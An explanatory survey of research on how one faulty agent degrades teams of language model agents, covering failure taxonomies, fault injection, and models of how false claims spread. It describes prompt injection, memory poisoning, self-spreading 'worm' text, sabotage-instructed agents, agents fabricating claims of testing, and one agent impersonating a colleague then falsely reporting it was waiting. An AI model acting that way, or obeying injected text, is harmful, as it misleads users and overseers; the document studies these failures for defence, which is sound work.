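# How one faulty agent degrades a group of language model agents, and the early warning signs

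## What a collective of agents is, and what can go wrong with one member

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that generates text, chooses what to do next over several steps. Software around the model feeds it messages and observations, keeps some of the history, and carries out the actions it chooses, such as running code or searching the web. A collective is several such agents that work on one task by exchanging messages or having their outputs combined. Developers build collectives to divide long jobs among specialists and to have one agent check another's work. But one agent's mistake can also spread to the others, and researchers have begun to measure how far it spreads, how much damage it does, and whether anyone could have noticed it in time.

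### A planner, a coder and a tester

Suppose three agents have to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The planner turns the user's request into a specification: sort the list, return the middle value, and for a list of even length return the mean of the two middle values. The coder reads the specification and writes the function. The tester runs it on a few lists and replies with an approval or a description of the problem. Each text one agent sends to another is a message. A round is one cycle of reading and answering, so if the tester rejects the function and the coder revises it, a second round begins.

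A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a team as a directed graph, where each point is an agent and an arrow from one agent to another means the first reports to the second. In the paper's linear teams, messages go one way, from planner to coder to tester. In flat teams, every agent exchanges messages with every other. Hierarchical teams combine the two, with the planner instructing the coder and the tester, who also talk to each other.

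These names can mean different things in different studies. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "flat" for a chain with one extra branch that takes a worker's evidence straight to the final decision. This structure is closer to Huang's linear team than to Huang's flat one.

### One bug, six causes

Suppose the coder returns a median function that works for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length gives the upper of the two middle values instead of their mean. The tester tries three lists, all of odd length, and approves the function. The faulty code could have come about in at least six different ways.

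The coder may have slipped. Language models usually pick their words by random sampling, so the same agent with the same specification can get the function right on one run and wrong on the next. If the underlying model is too weak for the task, however, it will fail on most attempts, and asking again will not help much. The coder may also hallucinate, which means asserting something with no basis in anything it has read or done. For example, its message might state that Python's `median_high` function averages the two middle values (it returns the larger one), or that it has already tested even lengths when it has run nothing. The coder may also have lost its context, so that the planner's sentence about even lengths, forty messages back, no longer affects the output. Agents can lose their role in the same way, as when a coder starts reviewing the plan and stops writing code.

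The other two histories involve an adversary or a hidden aim. An agent that reads web pages, files or email can come across text that someone wrote to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes how a crafted document, retrieved in a routine search, can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and alter its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. In the example, a comment in a code library could have redirected the coder. Finally, the coder may be a saboteur from the start, because whoever configured it asked for errors that a tester would miss, or because the model itself pursues an aim that conflicts with the task. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including lying strategically. "Faulty agent" is a wider term for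 any member whose outputs are often wrong, whatever the reason.

The tester receives the same function in all six cases, and most of the evidence that would distinguish the causes is outside the message. Repeated runs would distinguish a slip from a weak model. The coder's full input would show the hostile comment or the missing sentence, and its configuration might show an order to sabotage. A tester in an ordinary team has only the message, and fluent text is a poor guide to accuracy because a model can state a fabrication as smoothly as a fact.

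Behaviour that looks malicious can also have an innocent cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) recount a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. In a security log this would look like impersonation. Wang and colleagues trace it to a bad planning step, in which the agent chose to rename an account when searching the directory would have been enough.

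A member that seems faulty may be working correctly, with the fault in the channel that carries its messages. Zhou and colleagues disrupted the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs over 100 tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. When they suppressed the final handover of evidence, the failures always gave an immediate signal, at least in the runs with complete detection records. When they delivered a readable message with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate signal. In one such run, a verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The answer was correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the task also required the evidence, so the percentage partly reflects a strict definition of success. Still, the receiving agent had no more reason to suspect the channel than to suspect the sender.

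### Failures that need no attacker

The usual starting point for studying how ordinary teams fail by themselves is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. Six expert annotators examined 200 traces, which are complete logs of runs, from seven open-source frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the team did not achieve the task's objective. They identified fourteen failure modes, which fall into three groups.

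| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
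| Verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

None of the fourteen requires an attacker. The median function fits two of them: the coder disobeyed the specification and the tester verified incompletely.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lower in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three annotators with software backgrounds sorted failures into four broader categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the primary category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for several raters. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later annotators had to choose one main category per failure. But repairing a failure requires that judgement, and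 trained people often differed on it.

A failure mode also describes a symptom without identifying its cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The mode "verifying incorrectly" applied to 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handover, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. Over all 95 runs, 42% began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, 26% with a fabrication and 11% with an observation that an agent misread or dropped. No human has yet checked these annotations for agreement, and Wang and colleagues expect a check to change some of the labels, so the order of the causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

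A run can show a MAST failure mode and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs on newer models and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash but also in 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%. The list also may not fit every kind of team, because Cemri and colleagues studied teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the modes (repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets) do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context.

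Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute much of capable models' failure at elementary tasks to a "spiky" capability profile. A person who is good at physics is usually competent at mathematics, but a model may handle expert coding problems and then fail at a simple web page. In their invented supply chain example, a forecasting agent analyses the market well but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses, all without questioning the number. Reid and colleagues argue that a human colleague might have done a sanity check, but a language model agent typically takes a peer's output as a valid premise.

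The scenario comes from a risk analysis written for organisations that control all their own agents. It shows how such a failure could happen, but not how common it is. The runs that Wang and colleagues examined provide some evidence that agents accept errors uncritically. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of them, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on regardless. Reid and colleagues gave unreliability priority over deception because, in July 2025, they judged that most organisational risk came from insufficient capability. They expected that this balance would need monitoring as models improved.

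### How to measure the damage

The basic measure of degradation is how far a group's score falls when one member is faulty. If the group scores S_clean on a set of tasks with every member working normally, and S_fault on the same tasks with one faulty member, the degradation is S_clean − S_fault. Dividing this by S_clean gives the relative loss. When scores are percentages, a fall from 50% to 40% is a loss of 10 percentage points but a relative loss of 20%, so a loss reported only as a percentage can mean either.

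A second comparison, between the group and a single agent, shows whether the group was worth using at all. Suppose a healthy team solves 80 tasks out of 100, the team with a faulty coder solves 60, and one agent working alone solves 70. The team solves 20 fewer tasks because of the fault, and the user would now do better with the single agent. A team's advantage is often small. Across the four kinds of task that Huang and colleagues tested, teams beat a single agent by 4.76 points out of 100 with GPT-3.5 and by 5.29 with GPT-4o, both now old models, and one faulty member could eliminate that advantage. A strict comparison would also give the single agent as much computation as the team, because it could use the extra computation to check its own work.

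Average scores hide one complication: some tasks would have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore pair each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and configuration, and compute what they call clean-conditional loss:

L_clean = (faulted runs that fail although the matched clean run succeeds) ÷ (all faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeds)

They also leave out the 318 of 16,200 faulted runs in their main experiment that ended before the message the fault was supposed to hit. But agents behave somewhat randomly, so a team that succeeded once may fail on a second try with no fault present, and this would count as damage. A second clean run of each task would show how much of the measured loss comes from this randomness.

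### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these measures need a faulty run whose fault the experimenter knows. Natural failures are unpredictable, and the annotators' disagreements suggest that people cannot always say who caused them. Most experiments therefore use fault injection, in which the researcher makes one agent or message wrong on purpose and watches the effect. *Aegis* (2025), for example, starts from runs that succeed with the model's randomness switched off, then corrupts the input or output of a chosen agent. If the run now fails, the researcher knows that agent caused the failure. A tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay just the handover from planner to coder. It logs the disturbed step in the same format as a normal one, so researchers can compare the two runs.

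Huang and colleagues plant faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, the standing instructions that define its role, so that the agent keeps doing its job while introducing errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject alters an agent's messages after it writes them, without changing the agent itself. By default, it puts errors in a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message from the chosen agent, which would mean two bad lines in a ten-line median function. With either method, the other agents don't learn that a member is faulty.

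An agent rewritten to make errors is more lifelike but harder to control. With GPT-3.5, such agents gradually lost track of the instruction to err as their teammates asked for corrections, and sometimes they made no errors at all. GPT-4o followed the instruction more reliably and so did more damage. The results therefore depend on how well the agent obeys the sabotage prompt as well as on how resilient the team is. AutoInject avoids this problem, but it is less lifelike because the coder's own reasoning remains sound.

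When other agents use a planted error, they may have ignored evidence against it, or they may not have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,191 faulted trials on single agents with tools in simulated retail and airline services. In one type of trial, the booking system reports that it has changed a flight when it has not. An agent that tells the customer "done" and only afterwards looks up the reservation has passed on the error before seeing any evidence against it. In 44 runs, the agent adopted the planted error and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs and after it in 27. A count of adopted errors therefore mixes credulity with a failure to look, and the two need different remedies.

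The deeper worry is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) examines a related problem, in which agents search for the cause of a fault in a database pipeline, and compares planted faults with real incidents from public code repositories. In a first sample, the two sets had no family of fault in common. Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that raised no error message, while the planted faults covered many kinds of structural defect. In a larger sample, GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause of 69% of the planted faults and 38 out of 39 real ones, DeepSeek V4 Flash found 41% and 2 out of 40, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 20% and none. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the real faults while the other two scored lower. This is thin evidence, since it covers only three models and the planted and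 real faults came from different environments, but it suggests that planted faults are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how often each will fail in use.

Some researchers try to make planted errors resemble natural ones. *CORRECT* (2025) pairs each successful run with the most similar human-annotated failed run and models the planted error on it. Even a close imitation may miss something. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the errors planted in multiplication problems covered nearly all the kinds of error the models made on their own. In 70% of the sampled traces from Qwen2.5, the injector had a more than 15% chance of producing the model's exact error. Training on the planted errors still did not teach the models to correct their own.

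## How an error spreads from one agent to the others

A false statement in one agent's message does harm only when another agent uses it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows one such statement through a team of agents that writes financial reports. A researcher states that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. The sentence reads like the correct ones around it. It enters an analyst's context (the text the analyst's model reads before answering), and the analyst calculates an 8.3% rise in costs. A writer then attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. The finished report is internally consistent, which is all that the last agent, a reviewer, can check without access to the company's filings.

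The researcher may have had doubts that never reached the analyst. An agent can have several candidate figures or conflicting sources, but the next step usually needs one number, query or plan. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the agent's choice enters the next agent's context with the uncertainty behind it unresolved, and how later steps treat it as settled. Attaching a confidence score would help only partly because, according to *LProp* (2026), a score leaves out the alternatives that a later agent would need to revise the figure.

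Where messages flow both ways, the claim can also return to the agent that made it. Suppose the researcher reads the finished report and finds its own figure in the work of three other agents. All three got the figure from the researcher, directly or indirectly, so their agreement adds no evidence. But the messages don't record where a claim came from, so the researcher can't tell a repeated claim from a confirmed one.

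Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions about company filings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, a search found 96.8% of the planted figures in the researcher's text, 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the reviewed report. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini agents, a GPT-4o judge without access to sources caught 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as they change form. This is plausible, but the judge's detection rate may have dropped partly because the writer left some errors out. The search for planted figures also misses errors derived from a figure that no longer appears in the text, such as an 8.3% rise calculated from a false starting number.

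Natural errors also pass through several steps before anyone sees a failure. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, a median of five recorded hops separated the first fault from the visible symptom. In the runs they took from Who&When, a public collection of failures, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten runs.

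### What happens at a single handover

An agent that receives a message may pass on an error, correct it, or abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes these outcomes because a message can raise the receiver's risk of error if the sender is wrong and lower it if the sender is right.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handover, in which an upstream agent drafted an answer and a downstream agent with its own evidence gave the final one. They compared the downstream agent's answers with and without the draft on 750 questions from five benchmarks covering database queries, reading comprehension and questions that draw on several documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the main set of drafts. The downstream agents were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi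 K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus.

The receiver could answer correctly by itself in 2,667 cases, but it got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong after reading the draft. The error rate reached 32% for the worst combination of receiver and benchmark. The draft was right in many of the 2,667 cases, so the error rate after a wrong draft must be higher than 11.1%. Gong and colleagues audited 82 of the switches from a right answer to a wrong one and found that in 77 the receiver had adopted the draft's specific wrong answer. If the draft had only distracted the receiver, the new wrong answers would have varied more.

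Several other explanations had little support. Deference to a "teammate" probably wasn't the cause, because relabelling the draft as unverified tool output, or removing its label, made no detectable difference on the benchmark with enough cases to test it. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft did not protect it either. A second attempt did not cause the damage by itself. On the database questions, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers when it saw the draft and 2 when it tried again without it. When the researchers reversed a draft's conclusion but kept its citations and format, the receiver's accuracy changed with the conclusion. Two annotators examined 60 reasoning traces and found that the receivers almost always cited relevant evidence but still followed the wrong answer.

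Agents have reason to keep reading one another's messages, because removing correct drafts lowered scores by 20.7 to 25.4 points. For receivers with their own evidence, help and harm nearly cancelled, with an average effect of −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). Wrong drafts could also help. On 69 questions that the receiver could not solve alone, wrong drafts from Kimi K2.6 raised the receiver's score by 19.1 points, often because the right answer appeared in the reasoning. On 18 questions that it could solve alone, they lowered its score by 22.8 points. The receivers in these tests had complete, correct evidence, which agents in ordinary use often lack.

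### What the chain calculation leaves out

A simple way to estimate the risk of many handovers is to multiply. Suppose that five agents work in a line, each does its step correctly 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and any one error ruins the result. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In general, if each of d agents fails with probability V₁, the chain fails with probability

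V_d = 1 − (1 − V₁)^d

which gives 41% here. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives this formula from the same assumptions and then relaxes the last one. If later agents can sometimes compensate for earlier errors, the formula gives only a coarse upper limit on the chain's failure rate.

Correction can change this result substantially. Suppose that each later agent still spoils 10% of the correct work it receives but repairs half of the faulty work. If p is the probability that the work is correct at one step, the probability at the next step is 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p). Starting from 90%, it falls to 83.5% by the end of the five-agent chain, and adding more agents barely lowers it further because it levels off at 83.3%.

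Correlated errors change these estimates. If all five agents run on the same model and fail on exactly the same tasks, the chain fails on 10% of tasks instead of 41%. But a reviewer with the author's blind spots will also approve the author's mistakes, so the repair rate of one half would be far too high.

### When a claim grows: the model in *From Spark to Fire*

The chain formula also has nothing to say about teams in which messages go round in circles. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of epidemics to this case. They follow a single false claim and write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted it in round t. An agent adopts the claim if it states it or relies on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. The model has three ingredients:

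- The infection rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim gets one particular reader to adopt it in one round.
- The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
- The message matrix A is a table in which the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it does not.

An agent without the claim stays free of it for a round only if every attempt to pass it on fails. The attempt by agent j succeeds with probability βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of the terms 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t), which gives

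sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The first part covers agents that keep the claim and the second covers new adoptions. While the claim is rare, every s is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and the square bracket is close to β times the sum of aᵢⱼsⱼ(t), because products of small numbers hardly matter. For all agents together this becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

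where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The long-run effect of applying A again and again depends on its spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Each round therefore multiplies the claim's reach by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) in the long run. This factor is greater than 1, and the claim grows, exactly when

βρ(A) > δ

In a complete graph of five agents, everyone reads everyone else, so each agent has four sources and the spectral radius is 4. If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, a claim grows by about 10% a round at first, because 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 is more than 0.3. In a two-way star of five agents, four outer agents exchange messages only with a hub. A claim held by the hub can reach four agents in one round, and all four can send it back in the next. Its reach can therefore multiply by 4 every two rounds, or by 2 per round on average, so the spectral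 radius is 2. With the same β and δ, the claim dies out, because 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 is less than 0.3.

The condition determines whether a claim persists, not how many agents it reaches. Under the full equation, each agent in the complete graph eventually has about a 22% probability of holding the claim, which means roughly 1.1 of the five agents hold it on average. In the star, the expected number of holders rises from 1 to 1.1 before falling if the hub starts with the claim, but drops immediately to 0.8 if an outer agent does.

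The condition is even less reliable for a one-way chain. The chain's spectral radius is zero because a claim that moves only forward runs out of new readers after the last agent, so the condition can never be met, however infectious the claim is. Yet with β = 0.92 and negligible recovery, one attempt at each of four handovers would bring the claim to the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%, and repeated rounds would raise this further. A user who sees only the last agent's output could therefore still receive the claim, despite the low spectral radius.

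### What Xie and colleagues measured

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology.

| Topology | β | δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some backward links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
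| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is a weak test of the model because each fit chooses two parameters to match four data points. A meaningless codeword also gives an agent no reason to doubt or correct it, so δ near zero is not surprising. With almost no recovery, the condition predicts growth in nearly any team where messages can circulate, and it wrongly predicts decline in the chain, where 92% of agents ended up with the codeword. These results measure copying, not how readily an agent would adopt a claim that conflicted with something it knew.

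When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of real attacks, the fit was looser, and the shape of the team explained only part of the outcome. LangGraph and CrewAI, two software frameworks for building agent teams, both ran with a star layout, but attacks succeeded in 99.7% of runs on LangGraph (fitted β of 0.47) and 42.2% on CrewAI (fitted β of 0.22).

The single-seed experiments used a more realistic claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers placed it in the first agent's standing instructions in six frameworks, with three or four agents each. In five of them every agent eventually adopted the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but it did not stop the spread. In the two star-shaped teams, a claim that started at the hub reached all the agents, while one that started at an outer agent reached 15.9% in CrewAI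 and 9.7% in LangGraph.

In other runs, the falsehood appeared in an ordinary message, and its success depended mostly on the wording. Each combination of framework, task type and wording had 60 runs. A bare false claim corrupted the final result in under 12% of runs in every combination except one, where the rate was 46.7%. When the same kind of claim was presented as an official instruction or an urgent security warning, it succeeded in 76.7% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 31.7% to 51.7% in CrewAI. In the model's terms, official wording raises β. Xie and colleagues used this idea to design a defence that traces claims through the message record.

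They also argue that late correction is harder because other work already depends on the claim. Their evidence is that interventions at steps 2, 4 and 6 came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 polluted rounds. That count would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly, so it shows that damage accumulates, but not that agents become more resistant to correction.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer an alternative that handles one-way chains. They compare a normal run with a disturbed run of the same task and estimate how much of a change in each agent's input reappears in its output. They then add up the effect over every path by which messages can travel:

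total effect = I + W + W² + … + W^L

W holds the estimated effect of each agent on each of its readers, and L is the number of handovers on the longest path. If agent A passes 0.8 of a change to B, B passes 0.8 of what it receives to C, and A also passes 0.3 of the change directly to C, the total reaching C is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.94 of the original change. A finished run has finitely many paths, so the sum needs no growth threshold. Where agents exchange several rounds of feedback, each turn counts as a separate point in the graph.

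Yu and colleagues tested this on six kinds of team and three Qwen models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. The predicted sensitivity of different set-ups had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured sensitivity, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the result directly. The tests used questions that had played no part in the fitting, so they give better evidence than a curve fitted to its own data. But the method predicts how much the content of the final output changes, and the answer can still be right after a large change.

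### Chains in which the error shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that teams reduced mistakes, contrary to the impression left by *From Spark to Fire* that teams amplify them. They ran 250 two-agent and 250 three-agent chains on ten subjects, including the Roman Empire and CRISPR. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

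The main measure was a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which combines a comparison of each claim with reference facts and a language model's judgement of whether the claim has support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Jamshidi and colleagues divide the last score by the first to get an amplification factor, where a value below 1 means that error shrank. The factor was 0.64 in the three-agent chains and 0.84 in the two-agent chains.

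The improvement had a price. Over the three-agent chains, factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, and response quality fell by an average of 0.017 at each handover. A falling hallucination score together with falling accuracy sounds contradictory, but an agent can lower its score by deleting a doubtful claim or replacing it with something vaguer. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked what became of the claims from one agent to the next:

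| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Preserved | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected, so that valid content was lost | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

The order of the models accounts for some of the improvement from 0.422 to 0.272. The published averages for each model match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama always went last in the three-agent chains. A further test varied the order. Chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged about 0.418 when it went first, so it scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower at the end of a chain. That difference is a better estimate of the effect of reading earlier answers, and it is a little over half of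 the improvement in the main experiment.

### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is that Xie and colleagues planted their errors, while Jamshidi and colleagues mainly studied errors that the models made by themselves. The design of *Hallucination Cascade* includes chains with planted errors, but the paper reports no separate results for them. Other evidence suggests that planting an error is not enough to make it spread. Bare false claims mostly failed in Xie and colleagues' message experiments, and the share of planted figures in Singh and Pawar's reports fell at every stage.

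It seems to matter more whether the next agent can check the claim. A model that reads a false sentence about photosynthesis has probably learned the correct version in training, but no model has learned where an invented company keeps its data, so nothing in its training contradicts an outdated notice about it. The notice in Xie's experiment also had the authority of a standing instruction. The agents' jobs differed too. Jamshidi's agents rewrote an answer to a question they could all see, so each had a chance to improve it. A coder given a specification has to build on it and usually has no reason to check each line.

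The two studies also measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents held one particular claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. An average can fall even if a single dangerous claim remains, and in Jamshidi and colleagues' data, agents preserved or amplified the claim in 28.6% of transitions. Improvement in the rest of the answer would not help someone who relied on one of those claims.

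*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations, because the agents in its experiments were honest and could often check the falsehoods planted in their teams. Three copies of a model debated a question over several turns, after one, two or all three had read a passage supporting a wrong answer. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the debates covered 98 factual questions, 114 moral judgements and 183 commonsense puzzles.

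A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by no more than 0.06, so the harm came from the false content, not the extra text. The style of the passage made little difference, as the odds of an error changed by no more than a third whether it read like propaganda, rumour or plain fact. This doesn't contradict the effect of official wording in *From Spark to Fire*, because Becker's styles changed only how a fact sounded, while Xie's wording turned the claim into something an agent was supposed to act on.

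Becker and colleagues measured what discussion added by comparing each debate with a majority vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number of them misled. With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse by 0.07 to 0.12, so the two sound agents had protected the group mainly by outnumbering the third. With two or three misled agents, discussion usually helped, by up to 0.24 when the group decided by vote. But a debate in which all three agents had read the false passage still scored 0.16 to 0.45 below a single agent that hadn't read it.

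The false answer spread because the misled agent disagreed with the other agents more often than sound agents did, in 50% to 93% of pairs against 7% to 39%, and each disagreement was another chance to change an agent's answer. Sound agents adopted the misled agent's answer no more often than that of a sound agent who disagreed with them. When the last speaker decided the group's answer, the group adopted the false one in 24% to 62% of cases if the misled agent spoke last and in at most 17% if it spoke first.

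True information could spread at least as well as false information. On the commonsense puzzles, one agent with a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain that three such agents produced, while one agent with a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss that three produced. This fits the idea that agents resist a claim when they can judge it independently, though the advantage of true information was smaller on factual questions and absent for one model. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged effective, so the harm was greater than an average false passage would cause.

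Becker and colleagues reduced the damage by adding one sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 when the group voted. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Gong and colleagues told receivers to put their own evidence first, but this did not reduce the number of correct answers the receivers gave up. A warning about a supplied document may work better than a warning about a colleague's conclusion, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

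### Text that makes each reader pass it on

An ordinary false claim spreads only if the next agent has some use for it. An attacker can get around this by writing text that misleads the agent reading it and also makes that agent pass it on. *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early demonstration, simulated up to a million agents that could read images, kept some in memory and chatted in pairs. One manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to start an infection that grew exponentially.

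*Cowpox* (2025) uses the infection equations from that work, where β is the probability that a carrier infects the agent it is talking to and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that share is three quarters. The 2 appears because only one agent in each pair can be infected by the other. As in *From Spark to Fire*, the outcome depends on whether transmission outpaces recovery, but here an attacker designs the text to make β as high as possible.

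*Cowpox* proposes that the defender control a small group of agents that examine what the others produce and use the infection's own means of spreading to counter it. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that existing defences that circulate a more contagious cure make agents' responses more alike and suppress the symptoms without restoring the infected agents.

By 2026 the demonstrations had moved beyond simulated chats. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports hostile text that spreads between different agent frameworks in production use, without human action, through files that agents save and later reread. The study finds that reading a file can be more dangerous in such systems than writing one, because the text can change what the agent does next. Conventional security concentrates on preventing unauthorised changes to files. Saved files also make recovery harder,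 because an agent whose context no longer contains the hostile text can pick it up again when it next opens the file.

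## What one faulty member costs a team working on a task

A false claim can reach every agent in a team without harming the finished work, if a later agent corrects it or the task doesn't depend on it. Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of teams with and without a faulty member, using six published multi-agent systems, four kinds of task and two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

### Six teams with one bad member

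| System | Structure | How it works | Faulty member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Five agents follow the workflow of a software company | Code engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | An analyst, a coder and a tester work in turn | Coder |
| Camel | Flat | A "user" agent instructs an "assistant" agent | Assistant |
| SPP | Flat | One model plays two to five personas | Programmer |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Two debaters argue and a judge decides | One debater |
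| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Four agents work together over several rounds | Solver |

The tasks were 164 Python programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences with ambiguous words to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare, scored against human judges' verdicts. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming problems. In each run, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty by either rewriting its profile or altering its messages. All scores run from 0 to 100.

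| Structure | GPT-3.5, no fault | Profile rewritten | Messages altered | GPT-4o, no fault | Profile rewritten | Messages altered | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

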